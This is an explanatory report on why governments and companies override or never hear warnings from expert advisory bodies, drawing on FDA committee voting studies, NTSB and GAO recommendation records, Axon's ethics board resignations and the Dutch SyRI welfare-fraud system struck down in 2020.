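# Why warnings from expert advisory bodies about new technologies get ignored

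## What advisory bodies are, and when a warning counts as ignored

Governments and companies often consult experts before they introduce a new technology. Many do so through an advisory body, a standing group of experts with the formal task of advising but no power to decide. These bodies give opinions on medicines, aircraft equipment, police technology, personal data laws and, in recent years, advanced AI models. Sometimes they warn against a plan and the minister or company goes ahead anyway, or never takes in the warning.

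Warnings fail at different points on the way to a decision, so no single reason explains why they get ignored. Europe's data protection authorities, which supervise how organisations handle personal data, have met most of these failures. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed 70 of their staff across all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. The same EU regulation obliges every member state's government to consult its authority on draft laws that involve personal data. Several interviewees said that their government did not always do so, and one said that the authority had often learned of a draft law from journalists. Some were consulted but given a very short deadline. Others delivered an opinion, and legislators passed the law without regard to it. A longer deadline would not help an authority that is never consulted. The interviews give only the authorities' side and no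 counts, so they show that each failure occurs but not which is most common.

### Six kinds of body

A council of state reviews draft laws, usually before parliament sees them. Under the Dutch *Council of State Act*, the government must hear the council's Advisory Division on its bills, with a few exceptions such as changes to the budget, and the division may also advise unasked. According to the Dutch Council of State's introduction, *The Council of State*, each opinion ends with a judgment, the dictum, and the most negative dictum recommends that the government not introduce the bill. In *Contributing to the Quality of Legislation* (2025), a survey by ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, eight of 30 countries reported having an independent body that advises on legislation in general. Spain's council, one of the eight, disputed this, saying that it advises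 only the government and has no general role in legislation, according to the conclusions of ACA-Europe's *Seminar in The Hague from 17 to 18 March 2025* (2025).

Data protection authorities both advise lawmakers and regulate companies. Article 36 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires member states to consult them when preparing laws on the processing of personal data. The UK government's *Guidance on the Application of Article 36(4) of the GDPR* states that failing to consult adequately would breach the regulation. The GDPR also lets the authorities fine companies and suspend data flows, but they can give parliaments and governments only opinions. In Ireland, the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) allows the Data Protection Commission to send such opinions without waiting for a request. The EU's own data protection bodies, the European Data Protection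 Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), do similar work on European legislation. In February 2026 they adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), whose subjects include a proposed change to the definition of personal data.

Scientific committees advise regulators on evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes expert panels on the safety and effectiveness of medical products, and describes their recommendations as nonbinding but generally followed. Under federal regulations (*21 CFR § 14.1*), the FDA Commissioner can refer a matter to a committee "as a matter of discretion".

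Accident investigators and safety boards usually issue warnings after something has gone wrong, so most of their warnings concern technologies already in use. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and sends safety recommendations to those who can act on them, often the Secretary of Transportation, who decides what to do.

Companies set up ethics councils voluntarily. Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, had an AI Ethics Board of a dozen academics, attorneys, activists and former law enforcement officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

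The newest kind of advisory body is the AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. Britain's began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute. It tests models by agreement with the companies that build them, so it may address a warning to both the minister and the developer.

### What each kind may do

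The powers of these bodies differ more than their titles suggest. A binding opinion means that the decision-maker cannot lawfully act without the body's approval. In Malta, for example, researchers need the data protection authority's authorisation before they process genetic or health data, according to FRA. A duty to reply is weaker, and legally requires the decision-maker to answer advice within a set time or to give reasons for departing from it.

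| Kind of body and example | Must the decider consult it? | Does its opinion bind? | Can the public read it? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of state: Dutch Council of State | Yes, on nearly all government bills | No | Yes, from the week after adoption | Yes, under the government's drafting instructions, not under a statute |
| Data protection authority: Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Yes, on draft laws about processing personal data | Not on draft laws; it can give orders about the processing itself | The commission may address opinions to the public | The GDPR sets no duty to answer an opinion on a draft law |
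| Scientific committee: FDA advisory committees | Mostly at the Commissioner's discretion | No | Generally, and the public may attend and speak | No general duty to answer the committee itself |
| Accident investigator: NTSB | It needs no request | No | Yes, with the replies, in a free database | Yes, the Secretary of Transportation within 90 days |
| Company ethics council: Axon's AI Ethics Board | Only by the company's own promise | No | At times; the board was starting a public report on drones in 2022 | No |
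| AI safety institute: UK AI Security Institute | No; developers give access by agreement | No | In part | No |

None of the six can stop a government or company by advice alone. The NTSB comes closest to forcing an answer. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to state whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and to give a timetable for whatever it adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses.

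Each row describes one body, and practice may differ in neighbouring countries. ACA-Europe found a duty to answer the council's opinion in three of the eight countries it covered (Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands). Greece never publishes the opinions, and Spain usually publishes them only once the finished regulation is out. Practice also changes over time. In June 2021 a Dutch minister told the lower house that the council's opinions stayed unpublished until the government had replied to them, so outsiders could not read an opinion that never received a reply (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2021). A year later the council released the opinions that a member of the public had requested (Dutch Council of State, *Besluit op verzoek om informatie*, 2022).

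### Warnings, overrides and unheard warnings

In this report, a warning is a statement by an advisory body that a planned or existing use of a technology risks serious harm or illegality and should be stopped, delayed or changed. Much of what advisory bodies write contains no warning. In its answers to ACA-Europe's *ACA Questionnaire for the 2025 Seminar in The Hague*, the Dutch council reported giving about 340 mandatory opinions on national legislation a year, and said that a significant portion of all its opinions are not substantive and simply consent to the bill going to parliament. Counting those as advice followed would overstate how often governments heed warnings.

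A warning is overridden when the decision-maker receives it and goes ahead without addressing it. A warning goes unheard when it never reaches the people who decide, or reaches them without its substance. The two look alike from outside because in both cases the experts objected and the plan went ahead. But overriding a warning is a choice, sometimes a defensible one, and somebody can be held responsible for it. A warning can go unheard without anyone choosing to ignore it, for example when an official shortens a memo and leaves out the main point.

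Uptake is how far a decision changes in the direction advisers called for in their warning. It is easiest to grade on a five-step scale. In an invented country, the transport minister wants to license driverless buses. A standing committee of engineers believes the sensors miss pedestrians in heavy rain, and wants the licence held back until the manufacturer replaces the sensors.

1. *Never consulted.* The minister licenses the buses without asking the committee, whose members read about it in the newspaper.
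2. *Not read by the decider.* The committee sends forty pages. An official reduces them to "experts raise some technical points about weather", and the minister signs.
3. *Read and rejected.* The minister reads all forty pages, thinks the risk small next to the number of people whom human drivers kill, and licenses the buses unchanged.
4. *Partly adopted.* The minister licenses the buses with the old sensors but keeps them off the streets around schools on wet days.
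5. *Adopted.* The minister withholds the licence until the manufacturer has replaced the sensors.

A failure at any of the first three steps means the advice isn't used, and the pedestrians run the same risk. The steps are still worth separating because each failure needs a different fix. At the first step, if nobody asked the committee, there may be no warning to ignore, only one it would have given. Such cases leave few traces unless the experts speak up uninvited, so a tally of warnings on file will tend to miss them.

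### Why real cases are hard to grade

Axon's handling of its drone proposals fits at least two of the steps. In spring 2022 the company's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot of a Taser-equipped drone, which police would have used only where it might spare them from firing a gun. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced a much larger plan to place such drones in advance in schools and public places, linked to live camera surveillance. Nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) they wrote that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult the board, which would make the school plan a case of "never consulted". But they also wrote that before the announcement they had pleaded with the company to pull back, so Axon knew of the objection and "read and rejected" fits about as well.

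The grade also depends on the date. On the day of the resignations, Axon said it was pausing the project (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Someone grading the case that evening would have put it near "adopted", although the pause followed a public walkout and not the board's vote. By September 2023, The Markup was reporting that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase did not revive the school plan, but it makes the pause look less like a change of mind.

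Partial adoption causes a different problem, because a decision-maker can take up the subject of a recommendation but leave out its substance. In 2026 the NTSB compared two bills in Congress with its own recommendation on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The board wanted it required in all five categories of airspace that the comparison covers. The ROTOR Act would require it in all five and the ALERT Act in none. Showing this took a line-by-line comparison by the NTSB itself, and few advisory bodies have the staff to do that for every decision.

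The NTSB also has its own grading scale. *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from PHMSA, the US regulator for pipelines and hazardous materials, lists the board's grades for open recommendations: acceptable response, acceptable alternate response, unacceptable response, response received and response awaited. The "alternate" grade is sensible, since a department may remove a hazard in a way the board did not think of. But the board grades responses to its own advice, and an open recommendation can earn an acceptable grade before the work is finished. An acceptance rate, the share of a body's recommendations recorded as carried out, therefore depends partly on how strict the grading was.

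A written reply also doesn't prove that the person in charge read the warning. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a deadline of 90 days for replies to the NTSB, or 30 for urgent recommendations, and has staff coordinate each reply with every affected part of the department. A reply is therefore good evidence that the department dealt with the recommendation, but it doesn't show that the Secretary saw it.

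"Ignored" may also be the wrong word. Christiane Gerblinger, who studied three cases of supposedly ignored policy advice in Australia, argues that the description can be true but superficial. In one case, the government attacked an opposition plan to limit tax breaks for property investors and said it would raise 600 million dollars over four years. The government's own officials had estimated 3.4 to 3.9 billion a year in the long run. Gerblinger grants that the government appears to have simply overridden their advice. But the officials had kept so far from the political argument that the government could later say their advice confirmed its position. If a government can quote advice in support of a plan its advisers doubted, the advice lost some of its force because of how it was written.

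### Where a warning can stop

A warning can fail at six points between the first consultation and the aftermath of the decision. First, somebody has to ask the experts the right question early enough. Second, decision-makers have to understand the answer, which may reach them as a summary of a summary. Third, they have to believe it, and a minister who has sat through several false alarms (warnings of harms that would not have happened even without precautions) may have reasonable grounds for doubt. Fourth, even if they believe it, they may not act if the precaution looks too expensive, or if the people who would pay for it are not the people in danger. Fifth, they can let the matter drop if nobody has to answer the experts in public. Sixth, the advisory body has to survive giving unwelcome advice. Axon's board, for example, lost nine members within weeks of its vote.

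## How often expert advice is followed

Measuring how often a decision-maker follows its advisers requires public records of both the advice and the decision, and both exist for the FDA's drug committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee votes with the agency's later actions for 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) did the same for 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, as did Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) for 2017 to 2021 in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

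Two other American bodies track how often their own recommendations are followed. The NTSB publishes its results in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, does so in its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Most of GAO's recommendations concern management rather than technology, but it checks on them every year, which makes it a useful comparison.

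| Body and period | Sample | What counts as followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees, 2008–2015 (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross) | 376 meetings with a vote, on all medical products | The agency's action matched the vote within a year | 78% |
| FDA committees, 2010–2021 (Daval and colleagues) | 298 votes on drugs | The agency's action matched the vote by 30 November 2022 | 88% |
| FDA committees, 2017–2021 (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 88 meetings on drugs | The action matched the vote within a year; ties count as disagreement | 85% |
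| NTSB, 2025 | 125 recommendations closed that year | The board graded the response acceptable | 90% |
| GAO, fiscal 2025 | Past recommendations, over five years | GAO judged that the agency had carried them out | 77% |

These rates can't be ranked against each other, because each is based on a different definition of success. Some published numbers aren't acceptance rates at all. For example, the Dutch Council of State's yearly count of opinions does not measure how often ministers changed a bill the council had criticised.

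### After a vote against

In the drug data, the closest thing to a warning is a vote against approval. At the 219 meetings where they voted on a new drug, the committees favoured 149 drugs, opposed 66 and tied on four. Daval and colleagues checked on two dates how the FDA had acted on these votes.

| New drugs | Approved after a vote in favour | Not approved after a vote against | Overall agreement |
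|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 86% |
| By 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 88% |

The later count leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. Overall, the FDA agreed with its advisers about as often at both dates, but by November 2022 it had approved a third of the drugs its advisers had opposed.

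The choice of date also explains an apparent contradiction between the studies. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA was the stricter side in 75% of disagreements, while Daval and colleagues found that most disagreements over new drugs were approvals after a vote against. After one year, though, 22 drugs in Daval's sample had the committee's backing but no approval, and only 8 had been approved against its vote. The FDA was therefore the stricter side in 73% of disagreements, close to the earlier figure. By November 2022 the numbers were 5 and 20. The FDA often starts out more cautious than its advisers and later approves both drugs they backed and drugs they voted against.

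Not all of those 20 approvals were overrides. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, the median delay was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, and a company can produce new evidence in that time. But the agency seldom asked the committee to review new evidence, and it held a second vote on a drug in only eight cases. Six of those drugs had lost the first vote. All six won the second, and the FDA approved them.

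The FDA more clearly overrode its advisers on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of a further trial, but the FDA approved the drug before they came. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that critics objected to the 8.9% rate of fatal side effects in the earlier trial. The FDA also approved olaparib, another cancer drug, without waiting for the trial results its committee wanted. When a committee wanted to delay pembrolizumab for one type of breast cancer, the FDA did wait for the trial results, though it didn't take them back to the committee.

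Between 2008 and 2015, the FDA followed its advisory committees' votes 52% of the time on safety measures for medicines already on sale, such as a new warning on the label or withdrawal of the product, and 80% of the time on everything else. It departed from the vote in 13 of the 27 meetings on safety measures, and in 12 of those it failed to take the recommended measure within a year. Daval and colleagues found agreement on 23 of 26 safety votes, but they covered only drugs and gave the agency until late 2022 to act. Delay probably explains some of the gap, because a measure taken in the third year, after more patients have used the drug, counts as agreement only in Daval's study.

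### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overriding one of its advisory committees is its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Fuller data then suggested slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

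In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval, a route the committee had not voted on. This route allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. For aducanumab the marker was the reduction in amyloid plaque. Three members of the committee resigned within days.

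The FDA conceded that the trials had left the benefit to patients uncertain. It argued that accelerated approval exists for such cases, that the drug plainly reduced plaque, and that people with a serious disease and few treatments should not have to wait for certainty. This is a serious argument, and the committee's vote did not address it, because the members had judged the trial results and not the reduction in plaque. But the FDA could have asked them about plaque before deciding. On the five-step scale, the case belongs at "read and rejected", with a small element of "never consulted" because the FDA did not ask the committee about the basis for approval.

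Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug largely to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody learned who was right. The company said its decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy.

Approvals against advisers' votes, like that of aducanumab, attract attention partly because they are rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites the firm 3D Communications, which counted only six approvals against a negative vote from 2017 through 2022. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross report that the agency was more likely to disagree with a divided committee, but the aducanumab committee was nearly unanimous. Daval and colleagues cite the case as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without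 adequate justification. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, was among the three advisers who resigned over the approval, so he was not a neutral observer of this case, though the group's counts come from public records.

### Open files

The NTSB's 90% rate for 2025 covers only closed recommendations, 113 of them closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's web page *Safety Recommendations*, and a refused one doesn't lower the rate while it remains open. At the end of 2025, the board considered the response unacceptable on 197 open recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies. That year it closed 36 recommendations to them as acceptable and only seven as unacceptable.

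The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has a much better record if only closed recommendations are counted. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed five of its recommendations to the agency as acceptable and none as unacceptable, but another 38 were open with an unacceptable response. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (Trains.com, 2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the agency had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, or 6%.

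The 197 open refusals had built up over much longer than a year, so it would be unfair to add them all to a single year's closures. Still, the open list includes some of the board's most serious warnings. The board has called for ADS-B In, the equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, several times in two decades, including after a midair collision in Alaska in 2019. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the aviation regulator had yet to act on it when the board's chairwoman testified about the collision of January 2025 near Washington, which killed 67 people. The board made 50 recommendations after that crash. In Homendy (2026), *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, its chairwoman was still pressing for action on the open ones six months later. Calls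 for automatic train control also stayed open for decades.

GAO avoids this problem by tracking recommendations for a fixed period, whatever happens to them, but the rate depends on how long that period is. GAO reported a rate of 70% for fiscal 2024, when it allowed four years, and 77% for fiscal 2025, when it allowed five. If it counts from the year of issue, both figures describe the recommendations of fiscal 2020, and the rise reflects only what agencies did in the extra year. GAO's reason for the change is sensible. Its past data showed agencies still carrying out recommendations in the fifth year, which added four percentage points on average. But the rise from 70% to 77% doesn't show that agencies became more receptive. They had carried out 75% to 77% of recommendations within four years in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023.

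Some advice is followed only long after all of these windows have closed. In January 2008, GAO asked Congress to consider tightening the approval of certain Medicaid experiments, in which states try out changes to public health insurance. Congress acted in July 2025, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). A rate with no time limit would count this as a success, just as it would count a safety measure adopted 17 years after the warning.

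### A hundred recommendations

The rates in the first table count every recommendation equally. Suppose an advisory body makes 100 recommendations. Eighty are cheap to carry out, such as revising a manual, and the government accepts 95% of them. The other 20 are expensive, such as grounding an aircraft type, and the government accepts 45% of them.

A government might receive 100 recommendations, 80 cheap and 20 costly, and carry out 76 of the cheap ones and 9 of the costly ones. A minister could then truthfully tell parliament that the government follows its experts 85% of the time, even though it refused 11 of the 20 costly recommendations. If the costly recommendations are also those that would prevent the most deaths, the overall rate mostly reflects how often the government follows less important advice.

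The rate can even rise without the body achieving anything more. If it adds another 100 cheap recommendations the next year and the government accepts 95 of those too, the overall rate rises to 90%, but the government still carries out only nine of the costly ones. If the body stopped making costly recommendations, its rate would reach 95%.

Real lists also mix minor recommendations with major ones. After an anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator did so in March 2025, and the board lists this among its successes. The bulletin doesn't require companies to do anything, but it counts as much in the statistics as a rule on ADS-B In, which would require owners to install equipment in their aircraft. GAO's successes for fiscal 2025 include a change it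 recommended in 2020 to a guide on disaster grants, which now explains where to report suspected fraud.

None of these bodies publishes acceptance rates by the cost of following the advice, which would be the most useful figure. The drug studies partly fill this gap because they separate votes against a drug from votes in its favour, and advice on safety measures from advice on approvals. In both comparisons, the agency agreed less often with advice to stop or restrict something, at least over the longer follow-up for new drugs and within the one-year limit for safety measures.

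### Who grades the advice

Mixing easy and hard advice distorts the acceptance rate, and people often disagree about what counts as acceptance. At the NTSB, staff evaluate each reply and draft a grade for the board members to approve. GAO also decides for itself whether an agency has carried out its recommendations. Both have reason to want a good record, although GAO has reported missing its own 80% target.

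Small choices in grading change the result. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of its 2,148 recommendations on overlapping federal programmes, or 77%. Without the partly addressed ones, the figure is 72%. For 2025, the NTSB's web page lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures, while its annual report lists 113 and 12. The acceptable shares are close, at 88% and 90%, but the two sources give different counts of successful recommendations.

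Outside researchers have no stake in the results, but they have to simplify. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that reducing each meeting to one yes-or-no question loses the hesitation that members express when they vote. Daval and colleagues counted a meeting as favourable if the committee backed the drug for any use at all, and they could not systematically check whether the FDA then approved it for the same use. If a committee supported a drug for a small group of very sick patients and the agency approved it for many more, the data might still count the advice as followed. Some of the 97% may therefore be cases in which the FDA followed the advice only in part.

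### Advice that was never a test

A committee that expects a refusal may ask for less. Suppose the engineers in the driverless-bus example know that the minister has already promised buses by spring, so they recommend a leaflet for passengers about heavy rain instead of new sensors. If the minister accepts, this counts as one recommendation made and one carried out. Acceptance rates can't detect the missing warning because the engineers never wrote it down. The Australian officials Gerblinger describes, who kept their advice out of the political argument, may have done something similar.

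Advice can also match what the decision-maker already wanted. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement between the FDA and its committees, and the advice influences the decision only in the first. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly guess what it was going to do, or the agency may organise a committee to get the answer it prefers.

The FDA and its advisory committees would sometimes agree even if neither influenced the other. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 78% of the new drugs in the sample, and the committees had favoured 71%. If the agency had approved 78% at random, it would still have matched about 62% of the votes, because both sides say yes most of the time. It actually matched 88%, and it approved 97% of the drugs with a favourable vote against 33% of the others, so votes and decisions are clearly connected. These figures don't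 establish who influenced whom, because both sides had read much of the same evidence.

There is a little evidence on how committees are put together. Chaudhry and colleagues found that temporary members, who join for a particular meeting, made up half of the voters. The majority vote among temporary members matched the FDA's later action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. This difference would be expected if the agency picked temporary members who shared its view, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance. When temporary members disagreed with the agency, they usually wanted the drug on the market.

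These rates also leave out decisions made without consulting experts, which have become more common at the FDA. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee before approval fell from 59% to 6% between 2011 and 2021. The FDA agreed with the remaining votes about as often as before. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* takes the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside views. Daval and colleagues are more cautious and also mention the cost of meetings, greater use of internal reviews and the pandemic. If an agency consulted its advisers only when it expected to agree with them, its agreement rate would be high.

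### What advisers think

Advisers are much more pessimistic than these rates would suggest. The journal Nature (2024) sent a survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for science advice to governments, and almost 400 replied. Of those who answered the question, 78% said that science advisers lack influence in government, and 70% said that science advice isn't a routine part of government decisions.

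The survey is evidence of what people in the field believe, and it shouldn't be used to measure how often advice is followed. Fewer than 7% of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't compare particular pieces of advice with what governments then did. It asked about government as a whole, including the many decisions on which no expert was consulted, whereas the drug studies covered only cases where experts had met.

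A high acceptance rate and experts' reports that advisers lack influence can both be accurate. In the example of 100 recommendations, the government accepts 85, but an engineer who worked on one of the 11 costly recommendations it refused would still have good reason to tell a survey that advisers lack influence.

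## When the experts are asked, and about what

Acceptance rates measure what happens to advice after experts give it. By then a government has usually chosen when to consult the experts and what to show them, and both choices limit what a warning can achieve.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, change has become slow and expensive, because companies have invested in the technology and other systems depend on it. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma. In the driverless-bus example, engineers who advise before the first bus runs can only estimate how the sensors will cope with heavy rain. After ten years they would have accident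 records, but the city would have sold its old buses and lost its drivers. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

Governments often consult late because experts need a specific proposal to assess. A data protection authority, for example, needs a draft law to comment on. By the time a ministry has a draft, the minister may have promised the policy, officials may have spent money on it, and the budget may already include the savings, so heeding a warning means giving something up.

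This happened with two systems for finding welfare fraud and overpayments, SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia. Neither fully fits Collingridge's account, because advisers identified the main legal problem with each system years before a court did. The governments therefore had the knowledge they needed while the systems were still easy to change.

### SyRI before there was a law

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system) combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

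A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run one. They sent their files to a foundation, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and compared the combined data with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more points for rarer signs. One sign, for example, was having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. Anyone who scored above a fixed threshold became a potential hit. The foundation decoded the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which of them deserved a risk report. A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and the agencies had to investigate before they could punish anyone, but they could keep the report for up to two years without telling the person.

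Officials had been linking files this way long before parliament passed a law on SyRI. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the Dutch data protection authority criticised it, investigators moved the work into a closed environment they called the black box, which ran until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014, inspection teams carried out 160 joint projects and used SyRI or one of its precursors in 22 of them.

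Wilbert Tomesen, the authority's vice-chair from 2011 to 2018, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy that the authority had threatened the ministry with a financial penalty over the black box, and that the ministry had fixed the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). The authority could therefore force changes to a system that was already running, but it could only advise when the ministry set out to write a law permitting such systems.

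The ministry's commitment was already strong by then. Tomesen recalled that the minutes of a 2011 meeting between the authority's staff and ministry officials opened with a remark about the great political pressure to fight fraud. Some years earlier, the authority's chairman used to come back from regular visits to the ministry with the message that fraud had to be completely rooted out.

### What the advisers objected to

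The ministry sent the authority its bill in 2012. Tomesen remembered a request for advice but could not remember any particular question. The authority advised against introducing the bill. It argued that the ministry had not shown that it needed such a broad power, and that even if it had, it had not explained how it would limit the intrusion or tell people what it was doing with their data. Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013) records that the Council of State gave its own opinion on the bill in December 2012 and that the government replied the following March. Tomesen remembered the council as equally negative.

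The ministry made some changes and went ahead with the bill. The lower house passed it in September 2013 without debate. According to the minutes, the Senate passed it on 1 October, together with three other bills, with no debate and no vote in a sitting that lasted five minutes (Eerste Kamer, 2013). Tomesen said that advisers' opinions normally went to parliament with the other papers on a bill, so members could have read the objections, but the minutes don't show whether they did.

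The law left most of the details to a decree, which the government could adopt without another vote in parliament. Both bodies advised again in 2014. On 18 February the authority repeated its advice not to proceed and stressed the principle "select before you collect", meaning that the government should first decide which data it needs, on grounds that people can know and check, and only then gather them. On 15 May the Council of State asked for changes. The draft listed 17 categories of data, including housing, education, debts and pensions, and the council could hardly think of any personal data that the list left out. It suspected that the list was meant to give officials as much room as possible.

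The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, answered in a report to the king (Staatscourant, *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak*, 2014) and a letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2014).

| Objection | Raised by | Minister's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The data categories are too broad | Council of State; the authority made a similar point | He kept the categories and left the choice of data to the participants in each project. He moved some narrower definitions into the decree itself. |
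| Vague risk indicators could lead to a "fishing expedition" or arbitrary treatment | Both | The labour inspectorate would describe and justify the data behind each new risk model. |
| Data on administrative fines count as criminal data and should go | Council of State | He kept them as necessary. |
| Old data should be excluded | Council of State | He set no limit, but participants would have to justify using old data. |
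| The government should inform people | The authority; the council asked whether to notify those with a risk report | General publicity only. People could ask whether they were in the register. |
| Storage periods need tightening | The authority | He accepted a two-year limit in the register, and deletion within a month of data that led to no report. |
| The decree should contain the rules for the register of risk reports | Council of State | He accepted this. |

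Asscher defended the refusals by saying that projects differed, so no decree could list in advance the data that each would need. He also said that writing to everyone whose data passed through SyRI would take disproportionate effort and show "calculating citizens" how to avoid detection. These reasons rested on a judgment about priorities. Tomesen, quoting from memory, said that the explanatory memorandum to the SyRI legislation gave the fight against fraud more weight than citizens' privacy.

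The decree could be classed as "partly adopted", but the minister's concessions concerned storage, wording and where definitions were placed. He left the two central points, how much data the system could use and how anyone could check its choices, largely unchanged. Tomesen thought Asscher had not answered the objection at all. Where the minister had written that he could not specify the data in advance, Tomesen noted in the margin that in that case he should not do it.

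While the bill was going through parliament the year before, the government had assured members that the law gave no basis for using special categories of data, which include criminal records. When the Council of State quoted this assurance, Asscher replied that it was "not entirely correct".

The government adopted the decree before the lower house looked at it. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014) is dated 1 September. The council's opinion appeared in the government gazette three weeks later, and newspapers reported on the plans on 1 October. A committee of the house then asked to see the decree and what the advisers had changed in it, and Asscher sent both on 31 October.

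### The 2020 judgment

A group of civil rights organisations, joined by the country's largest trade union federation, took the state to court. On 5 February 2020, almost six years after the authority's second opinion, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology should help. The claimants did not dispute the state's estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud. They argued that SyRI had produced no useful results, but the court held that a government need not prove in advance that such a tool works. It found a pressing social need for the legislation. The authority had been stricter on this point, so the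 judgment did not support every part of the advisers' warning.

The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between that need and the intrusion. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because it said people would adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and people with a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased links, for example against poorer people or those with a migration background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards were enough without seeing the model.

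The judges also objected to how officials decided which data a project needed. Each participating agency judged only its own files, and no independent party weighed the combined effect beforehand. A steering group advised the minister on each project, but its members came from agencies that wanted to catch fraud. Asscher had offered this arrangement in 2014 in response to the objection about broad data categories. The court also repeated, in nearly the same words, the council's remark that hardly any personal data fell outside the list. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

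### Advice on a text

The advisers got the main legal point right although they had seen only the legislation. But the authority never learned what the model looked like. Tomesen said he had not needed to see it, but that the ministry should have described it. Nobody outside could test whether the indicators identified fraudsters or merely poor people, and the court later could not answer that question either.

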